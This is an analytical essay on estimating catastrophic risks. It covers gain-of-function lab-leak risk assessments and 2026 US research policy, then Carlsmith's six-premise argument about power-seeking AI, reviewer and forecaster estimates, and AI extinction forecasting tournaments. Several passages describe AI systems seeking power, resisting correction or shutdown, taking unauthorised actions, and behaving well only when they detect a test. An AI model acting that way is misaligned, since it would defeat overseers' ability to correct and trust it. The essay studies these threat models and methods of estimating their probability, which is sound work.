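In October 2014, the US government paused its funding for research of this kind on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS while its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity considered the risks and benefits (NSABB, 2016). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned an independent assessment from a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific. The lead investigator presented the results in January 2016, and *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes the method. The analysts used fault trees to estimate how often an infection would get out of containment, then simulated whether an outbreak would escape local control and how many people would fall ill. Where the literature had gaps, they interviewed laboratory staff, for example about how often experiments took place.

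The assessment was comparative. It estimated how much modifying a virus would change the risk of working with it, not how large the risk was to begin with. For example, it compared the chance of a laboratory infection with that for seasonal flu at level 2:

| Virus and level | Relative chance of an infection | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal flu, level 2 | 1 (by definition) | – |
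| Pandemic flu, level 3 | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| Bird flu, level 3 | 0.43, mostly infections of birds | 0.21 to 0.90 |
| SARS virus, level 3 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| MERS virus, level 3 | 0.01 | 0.006 to 0.02 |

Like the reactor study's ranking of accident paths, these ratios can be sound even if the rates behind them are wrong. But the ranges cover only the uncertainty that the analysts put into their simulation, and the table can't show whether the chance for seasonal flu is one in 100 or one in 100,000.

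Gryphon also did not resolve the dispute about ferrets. Casagrande said that greater transmissibility between ferrets could not be converted into a specific increase in how fast a virus would spread in a human city. Nobody knew whether the existing strains were already in the dangerous range. The analysts could say that wild bird flu spreads too poorly between people to cause a pandemic, that greater transmissibility would raise the risk significantly, and that only a small minority of accidents with even the most contagious flu viruses would start a local outbreak.

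Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, nevertheless read the full report as suggesting an absolute figure, a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of a pandemic from an accident in the United States. That range covers the whole country, while Fouchier's figure is for one laboratory, so the two aren't directly comparable. But even the lower end of the range is more than 600,000 times his figure, and the number of laboratories could explain very little of that difference.

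### American policy in 2026

The U.S. government has since barred federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", without a settled estimate of the probability of harm. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, defines this as work that could seriously harm society and has a "substantial risk" of making a biological agent more dangerous, for example by making it more transmissible. An independent body must review borderline projects before they can receive funding. A suspension that began in 2025 will continue until that review exists and the funding agencies, which have 180 days, have issued their guidance. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that forty projects remain paused and that Lipsitch worries the policy could prove too loose or too strict.

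Better data on the first link may be coming. A draft policy, open for comment until 19 October, would require institutions that receive NIH money to report every confirmed or potential laboratory infection and every incident at levels 3 and 4 (NIH, 2026). The present rules apply only to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, while the draft also covers naturally occurring pathogens. Calculating a rate from those reports will also require published figures on how many laboratories work at each level and for how long, which Lipsitch and Inglesby could not find in 2014.

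## Power-seeking AI: a six-step argument with a probability on each step

Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier had records of laboratory infections, though they disagreed about what the records implied. No AI system has ever taken power from humanity, so every probability in an estimate of that danger is a matter of judgment. Some analysts have therefore mapped the danger without estimating its probability. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) instead estimates how likely each step of a six-step argument is and multiplies the probabilities together.

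### Maps without a final number

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used fault trees, a method from reactor engineering, to show how an AI much more intelligent than humans could cause a disaster. The aim was to find the main uncertainties and the early events worth watching for.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) drew a larger map, starting from Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's 2019 diagram of the points on which experts disagree. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), extends the diagram to cover how people might build highly capable AI, how quickly it might improve, whether safety research would help, and how humans might lose control.

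In MTAIR's diagram, an arrow from one box to another means that information about the first should change the probability of the second, even if the first doesn't cause the second. The diagram is partly a risk map and partly a map of a debate, since a box about whether human evolution is a good analogy for AI isn't a step towards any harm. But it shows dependence that a numbered list wouldn't show. For example, whether advanced AI would pursue goals of its own affects whether it would try to improve itself, which in turn affects how suddenly it could become dangerous.

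The team built software that could store probabilities for the boxes, but postponed most of the work of collecting them from experts. That work is hard because, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes, people dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), Meyer used language models to convert written arguments, including Carlsmith's, into networks of probabilities within minutes, though he calls the validation preliminary. Even a perfect conversion would only reproduce an author's numbers, without giving them a stronger basis.

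*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a failure-mode analysis, declines to estimate a probability of extinction. It distinguishes three outcomes: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on comfortably but can no longer influence the future. In one of its sequences, a hazardous use of AI spreads, attempts to stop it fail, a catastrophe follows, and people fail to recover. The paper argues that each transition needs its own evidence. Evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster isn't enough to show that it could kill everyone, because people live in many places and some would probably adapt.

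They also define a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

They then explain that nobody can calculate it, because neither quantity has an agreed measure. They avoid false precision by not giving a number, but they also don't indicate whether they think the chance of extinction is one in ten or one in ten million.

### Carlsmith's six premises

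Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds research on AI risk. He worries that, because power helps with almost any goal, a capable AI system with the wrong objectives could have a reason to gain power and to resist attempts to correct it. That resistance would distinguish it from a hazard like spilled radioactive material, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

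His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, as the chain rule requires.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan, understand how power works and beat the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 65% | Progress may be too slow |
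| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Specialised systems that don't plan may do the work as well |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Testing may reveal most problems |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller failures may prompt precautions |
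| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | People may contain the systems |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | AI systems might create a good future |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilization. People could survive such an event, so his 5% is not a probability of extinction.

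In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10% without publishing new figures for the premises. Raising each of the first five probabilities by a seventh, so that 65% becomes 74% and 40% becomes 46%, is enough to double the product to 10%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

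### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of the argument, and 12 are public. It also funded the forecasting company Good Judgment to survey "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median answers. The table shows these medians beside the estimates of the ten reviewers who gave a definite figure for at least five premises.

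| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
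| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Nate Soares, who used a shorter version of the argument, put the total at 77% or more. A second anonymous reviewer gave mostly upper or lower limits and a total below 0.001%. The estimates differ by a factor of more than three million, although everyone was judging the same argument.

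Most of that range comes from Thorstad's answers to premises 3 and 5. If he kept his other figures but used Carlsmith's 40% for both, his overall probability would rise from 0.00002% to 0.7%. Among the other reviewers in the table, Garfinkel and Kokotajlo differ most, with overall probabilities a factor of about 108 apart. Their answers differ by a factor of 5 on premise 3, 3.2 on premise 5, 2.6 on premise 1, and only 1.1 on the premise about incentives to build such systems.

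Reviewers can also reach similar totals for opposite reasons. Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both arrived at 2%. Wallace doubted that anyone could build such systems by 2070, but he thought great damage was almost certain if the first three premises were all true. The anonymous reviewer was almost sure that people could build them but thought that warnings and corrections would probably prevent the damage. A new AI system that satisfied premise 1 would raise Wallace's estimate about tenfold and barely change the anonymous reviewer's.

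The superforecasters' answers imply a 42% chance that the first three premises are true, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but only a 0.5% chance that the last three are also true if the first three are, compared with his 25%. Carlsmith did not move far towards their total, partly because superforecasters have less of a track record on questions about the distant future. He also noted that they gave the systems in premise 1 an 80% chance but artificial general intelligence (AGI) only a 40% chance by the same date. Both answers can be right because the definitions differ, but he wasn't sure that the difference justified so large a gap.

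### Whether six steps push the answer down

Some reviewers thought that multiplying six probabilities made the final estimate too low. People are reluctant to assign a probability as high as 95% to a claim about the future, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. They may also find it hard to judge each premise as if the earlier ones had already come true. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

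Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) uses Carlsmith's own three-premise version of the argument. Carlsmith gives the premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. Soares gives them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. The number of premises can't explain that gap, because both used three. The agreement between Carlsmith's three-premise and six-step versions is not very reassuring, since he admits that he had grown used to thinking in six steps when he wrote the shorter one.

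His better reply is that a short argument can contain the same conditions, unstated, in one vague premise. Some events do require many things to happen. Estimating the probability of the whole story directly has its own bias. The forecasters in Istanbul thought a diplomatic break was more probable when the story included an invasion of Poland.

A few people have given both a direct estimate and a probability for each step. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He asked them to assume that somebody invents AGI. He set no deadline for the catastrophe and added a step to exclude deliberate misuse.

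| Who | Direct estimate | Product of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 65% | 44% |
| Bates's respondents | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| Experts among them | 39.1% | 29.6% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.2% |

The product is lower than the direct estimate in every case, as the critics would expect. But multiplying a group's average or median probabilities can give a different result from calculating each person's product first, so part of the difference may come from the arithmetic. Kokotajlo's direct estimate may also include catastrophes outside the six premises. Except for the superforecasters, the direct estimate is at most one and a half times the product. If the bias the critics describe causes this difference, its effect is small compared with the disagreement between reviewers.

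Soares and Lifland's deeper objection was that Carlsmith may have the structure the wrong way round, because avoiding a catastrophe may require many things to go right. If survival depends on five conditions, each with a probability of 80% given the others, the chance of survival is 33% and of catastrophe 67%. If catastrophe depends on five conditions, each with a probability of 50%, its chance is 3%. In fault-tree terms, the dispute is about whether catastrophe sits above an AND gate (every condition must hold) or an OR gate (any one failure is enough).

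Carlsmith also wrote a positive version of his argument, listing ways things could turn out well. But he only negated each premise and subtracted its probability from 100%. He still assumed that one favourable answer would be enough to avoid the catastrophe, so this version doesn't meet the objection.

The structure matters because the risk grows with the number of AI developers. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Premise 4 allows for this, because it requires only that "some" systems cause the damage. But a reviewer who imagines one typical developer will probably give too low a figure.

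### Other routes and shared causes

Carlsmith agrees that catastrophe could come by routes outside his premises. Someone without a strong incentive might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, or someone might accidentally release one that looked unattractive to use. A system might also seek power without meeting his definition of advanced AI. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, an adjustment he calls especially unprincipled. His total excludes human misuse of AI. Lifland, who gave 30% to the six-premise path, put the chance of an existential catastrophe involving AI by any route at 35% to 40%.

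The product is therefore a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI only for someone who accepts the six probabilities. Garfinkel need not believe that the risk is at least 5%.

Dependence between the premises can have a larger effect. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI will turn out to be either easy or hard to control, with an even chance of each. If it's easy, premises 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of 10%, 40% and 10%. If it's hard, they have 70%, 90% and 70%. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, exactly Carlsmith's figures, and multiplying them gives about 10% for the three together. But the correct calculation is

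½ × (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.1) + ½ × (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 22%

and the total for all six premises rises from 5.1% to 11%.

Carlsmith's estimate would contain this mistake only if he had given average probabilities instead of conditional ones, and he meant his figures to be conditional. In the example, learning that premise 3 is true should make us suspect that AI is hard to control, so the proper figures for the three premises would be 40%, 84% and 66%. Carlsmith warns that people may not adjust enough when they imagine the earlier premises coming true. The published numbers don't show how fully he or the reviewers adjusted.

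Dependence between the premises could also lower the overall probability. A trillion dollars of damage would frighten governments, which might then ban or restrict the systems responsible. Carlsmith compares this to nuclear accidents, which reduced the use of nuclear power. Premise 4 might therefore make premise 5 less probable, even though both are more probable if AI is hard to control.

### Bates's recalculation

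Bates, who has a background in health economics, thought a single product concealed how uncertain its inputs were. He borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used to study why we see no sign of alien civilizations. A computer picks one survey respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplies the answers together, and does this 5,000 times.

About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% gave a risk of at least 50%. The runs cluster at the low end because a high probability on one step can't make up for a low one on another. Four steps at 60% give 13%, and a fifth at 10% reduces that to 1.3%. If the sixth step is certain, the result is still 1.3%, since no probability can exceed 100%.

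Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean, calculated by multiplying the odds from all the runs and taking a root. This gives very small values much more influence than they have in an ordinary mean. When the computer draws each answer independently, the ordinary mean of the products should equal the product of the ordinary means, which was 18.7%. Bates puts the ordinary mean of the runs at perhaps 15%, so his method changes it little. The method shows that a minority of very high results keeps that mean far above the typical run.

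Which figure to use depends on the decision. If a clinic has two equally large batches of a vaccine, one causing a bad reaction in 1% of patients and the other in 49%, and nobody knows which batch a dose comes from, a patient's chance of a reaction is 25%, the ordinary mean. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 9%, which would badly underestimate the patient's risk. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe is in a similar position.

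Bates makes a stronger case that the spread matters for research. The clinic could test the batches before vaccinating anyone. Similarly, if the risk from AI is either very low or very high, finding out which may be more useful than refining the average. He found that one of the most informative steps was whether an AI system could grow powerful enough to disempower humanity. The average answer was 57% among all respondents and 76% among the experts.

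However, each of Bates's runs combines different people's opinions, and there is no reason to think that half the runs represent half the ways the world might be. Random drawing also pairs one person's optimism about an early step with another's pessimism about a later one, even though some people, such as Kokotajlo and Lifland, gave high answers throughout. Bates concedes that his method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

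The ten reviewers in the earlier table show how much this can matter. If each reviewer's answers stay together, the average of their ten products is about 10%. If we average the answers to each premise first and then multiply, which is the mean that random mixing would give, the result is about 5.5%. (Wallace gave no figure for premise 6, so both calculations use the other reviewers' average for him.)

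### Which premises recent observations can test

Observations from 2025 and 2026 are most relevant to premises 1 and 2. AI companies now compete to sell agents, systems that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer. This makes Carlsmith's main doubt about premise 2, that planning might not be very useful, much weaker than it was in 2021. Premise 1 also looks more probable, though it requires systems that can plan, understand power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it.

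Even if both premises were confirmed, most of the disagreement would remain. If Carlsmith, Garfinkel and Kokotajlo each assigned 100% to both premises and kept their other figures, their totals would be 9.9%, 1.7% and 63%. But the other figures might change too. Soares said his odds would be much better if AGI arrived after 2070, so an early arrival would also make him more pessimistic about the later steps.

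Evidence on premise 3 is harder to interpret. Developers have disclosed incidents in which AI agents took actions that nobody had authorised, so their control over these systems is imperfect. But an agent that oversteps its instructions to finish a task isn't necessarily seeking power. The premise also compares the difficulty of building safe systems with the difficulty of building dangerous ones that still look attractive. And failures that developers detect before release give some support to Carlsmith's expectation that ordinary testing will reveal many problems.

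Evidence about whether systems can deceive their testers would be more useful. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, separately considers whether AI systems will know that they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can study this in existing systems. A system that recognised a test could behave well only while it was being watched, so a clean test result would be little evidence of how it would behave in use.

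Premise 4 remains untested, since no incident has come close to causing a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The premise becomes more probable if smaller failures keep recurring after developers say they have fixed them, and less probable if each failure leads to lasting precautions.

Nothing observed so far tests premise 5 directly either. People get practice from containing today's agents, but Carlsmith's premise is about systems that may be better at strategy than the people trying to contain them.

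No experiment could settle premise 6, because it is mainly a judgement about what makes the future valuable. The superforecasters gave it 40% and Carlsmith 95%. Replacing his figure with theirs would reduce his original total from 5.1% to 2.2%, without changing what he expects AI systems to do.

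## Forecasting tournaments on AI extinction: probabilities without a shared map

The reviewers of Carlsmith's argument all judged the same six premises. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict events, asked many more people only for the probability that AI causes human extinction. Each person could have any route to extinction in mind, or none in particular.

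### The tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 were superforecasters. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century.

An ordinary forecasting contest pays people for accurate predictions, which doesn't work for extinction because nobody would be alive to receive the money. The organisers knew the subject was a poor fit. A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had written in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to it because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The tournament therefore paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and also predicted other participants'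 forecasts accurately.

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. If each forecaster expects the others to work hard at finding the right answer, her best way to predict them is to work hard at finding it too. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions whose answers later became known. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcome, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. But hard work helps only if there is evidence to find, and the test doesn't show that the method works for an event with no precedent.

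Each participant gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report the spread of the answers:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

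The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of AI extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, at least 100 times any estimate from the least worried quarter of superforecasters.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were supposed to bring the two groups' views closer together. Few people changed their minds, despite having four months and money at stake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) adds that people who gave a high risk for AI also tended to give high risks for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Part of the disagreement may therefore have had little to do with AI.

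In the peer-reviewed paper *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when no result would ever show they were wrong. They note in support that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was, which counts against them under reciprocal scoring, although someone can misjudge other people's opinions and still be right about AI.

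Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% is the median estimate of the experts willing to spend months on the question, and others in their fields might have answered differently.

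The format of a question can affect estimates even more than the choice of respondents. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability for extinction from AI was 2%. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. Asking for percentages may pull people towards figures above 1%, while the lightning example may pull them towards very small ones. Superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and were probably less susceptible, but nobody ran the same comparison on them.

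### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and a single subject. It recruited 11 AI experts who were worried about the technology and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, wrote to one another and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

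| Median estimate | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the drop from 25% to 20% may not have resulted from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention AI had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

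The participants also searched for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether ARC Evals, which tests AI models and is now called METR, would find that AI systems could operate on their own and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

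To see why even a good crux does so little, take someone who puts the risk at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. If that answer would lower her estimate to 6.2%, the other must raise it to 29.7%, because the two have to average out to what she believes now:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

She will most likely end up slightly more worried. For at least half the participants in each group, the best question was about this informative or somewhat more so.

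The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. They still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These questions closely resemble the links of a risk map. If the forecasters had been asked to give a probability for each, the tournament's report could have shown which link accounted for most of the eightfold difference between the medians.

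But a map might not have satisfied the sceptics, because they tended to distrust arguments with many steps. They started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on such probabilities. They say that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't count as one. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubts it.

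A forecaster could support her estimate with past cases, as an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a set of cases a *reference class*. For extinction from AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths, but none of these helps much in predicting whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

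Even thousands of relevant cases may not be enough for a reliable estimate. titotal took a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a regular pattern, and extended the pattern to an attack that kills everyone. This gave a chance of 3 in a billion over 50 years. He advises against taking that figure seriously, because the attacks in the data differ in size by a factor of about 1,000 and the extension covers a further factor of 10 million. A slight bend in the trend line would make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

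A forecaster could also use a tested theory, as astronomers did for asteroid 2024 YR4, but no similar theory exists for technological progress and politics. In their written explanations to one another, the tournament's participants speculated about what a powerful AI might do and used hardly any quantitative models.

That leaves her judgement, backed by a record of good forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that success at predicting elections is weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction. They add that a record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates the probability of rare events, a claim we can check with arithmetic.

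### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Forecasting contests often use the *logarithmic score*. The penalty on each question is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% probability gets a penalty of 0.36 if it happens and 1.20 if it doesn't.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always states the true probability, and G does too, except that she never goes below 1%. For an event with a true probability of one in a million, her answer is 10,000 times too high. How many questions would they each have to answer for F to have a 95% chance of the better average score?

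G's habit affects only one question in 100. On those questions it costs her 0.0025 on average, so over all questions the cost is 0.000025. Meanwhile luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.5 in either direction. The difference becomes visible only when the luck has averaged out, and the number of questions needed grows with the square of the ratio between the two. If ε is G's minimum, here 0.01, Narayanan and Kapoor's rule is

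N ≈ 1/ε⁴ = 100 million

With the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the number of forecasts needed is 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. This figure and the logarithmic one both leave out constants. Including them makes the logarithmic figure about two billion. No one will ever make enough forecasts to reach either number.

However, most of this difficulty comes from the set-up. If F and G answer the *same* questions, luck affects their scores equally on the 99% of questions where they agree, so it cancels out and about 110,000 questions are enough. If the organisers also ask only about events with true probabilities below 1%, the number falls to about 1,100. Larger errors take even fewer questions to detect. Suppose G gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Her figures imply that about three will happen, with only a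 5% chance that none will. If none happens, we have good reason to think her figures are too high.

So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration "empirically undetectable". Organisers could detect it with a contest made up of rare events. But such a contest would show only that G exaggerates the probability of the kinds of rare events it included. To apply the result to AI, we would have to assume that she makes the same mistake there, which brings back the reference class problem, a better objection that no scoring rule can remove.

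They also suspect that the scoring rule pushes forecasts up. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who exaggerates the probability is penalized only slightly. They conclude that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of her range. A note makes this more exact: she gets the best expected score by stating the average of her range, which a few high possibilities can pull well above the middle. Somebody deciding how much to spend on prevention needs that average, as in the vaccine example, so for that purpose it is not a distortion.

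Reciprocal scoring could produce more agreement in a later tournament without anyone having learned anything, because the medians from 2022 are now public and the easiest way to predict other forecasters is to start from 3% or 0.38%. Forecasts of other people's opinions are also easy to misreport. After critics noticed an error over a question of this type, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on a newer panel, which *Introducing LEAP* describes.

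### Replies

Molly Hickman, a co-author of the tournament paper who later worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", they rely on some idea of how large a negligible risk is. They come close to giving a number when they discuss Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who had called herself an optimist with a 15% probability of doom. They would call someone an optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower, roughly one in 7,000.

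A stated probability also lets other people check the reasoning. Hickman imagines two people, one who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Then AI helps someone shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance, so she raises her estimate to one in 1,000. The second had given it an 80% chance, so he moves only to 10.2%. Hickman argues that the size of each change shows what each person had expected.

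In fact the first person's numbers are impossible. If an attack has a 1% chance, and the risk after an attack is one in 1,000, then that route alone contributes

0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

which is already ten times the total she started with. This probably helps Hickman's case more than it hurts it. Nobody could have found the mistake if the person had said only that the risk was tiny and that a cyberattack would worry her.

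Forecasters are harder to hold accountable for predictions about extinction than for predictions about near-term events. Hickman's example of a near-term event is Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% probability in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February, so their forecasts could be checked within weeks. A forecast of extinction by 2100 can't be checked that way, so a forecaster can be judged only on her shorter-term predictions.

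One commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in their claim that restricting AI would increase it. Their answer, in a footnote, is that people who want to limit others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a political principle, and someone could instead hold that developers should have to show their products are safe.

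Another reader asked what precautions the forecasters were assuming. An astronomer can give the chance of an impact if nobody deflects the asteroid. Forecasts about AI usually include a guess about how people will respond. The three participants who became less worried, for example, did so because politicians had started to pay attention. If a government relaxed because of their lower figure, it would remove the reason the figure had fallen. Forecasters could avoid this by giving two probabilities, one for each policy under discussion.

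CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, takes a middle position. It compares the problem to a die on which one side certainly has a star, three more might have one, and the other two have none. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6, and a single number would hide how much is unknown. A range like this seems to describe what the experts know better than 3% does, although somebody still has to decide which sides might have stars.

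### When 241 language models agree

In November 2026, for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Because the question includes disempowerment and sets no date, the answers aren't comparable with the tournament's.

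| | AI researchers (1,321) | Language models (241) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

Kauk says that the 241 answers are not independent and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. The models learned from much of the same writing, including published surveys on this question, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. If that average is wrong, asking more models would repeat the error. If the answers were independent measurements of one quantity, their average would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points, a precision that nobody could claim for the risk from AI.

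The three groups' figures for asteroid 2024 YR4 also agreed closely, but new telescope observations could have shown all three to be wrong. The models' 10% estimate wasn't based on any observations. Models released after early March 2026 agreed more closely than older ones, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points instead of 5.5, but this may only be because they shared more training data. More expensive models gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk considers whether the more capable models might have some information about their own abilities, but his data can't show that they do.

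This is not because AI is bad at forecasting. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a contest on questions with known outcomes, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that nobody yet knows how far this skill extends to other types of question. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts, the type a risk map needs.

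### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the groups' forecasts with the results. On four AI benchmarks, both groups had expected much slower progress than occurred. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

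| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
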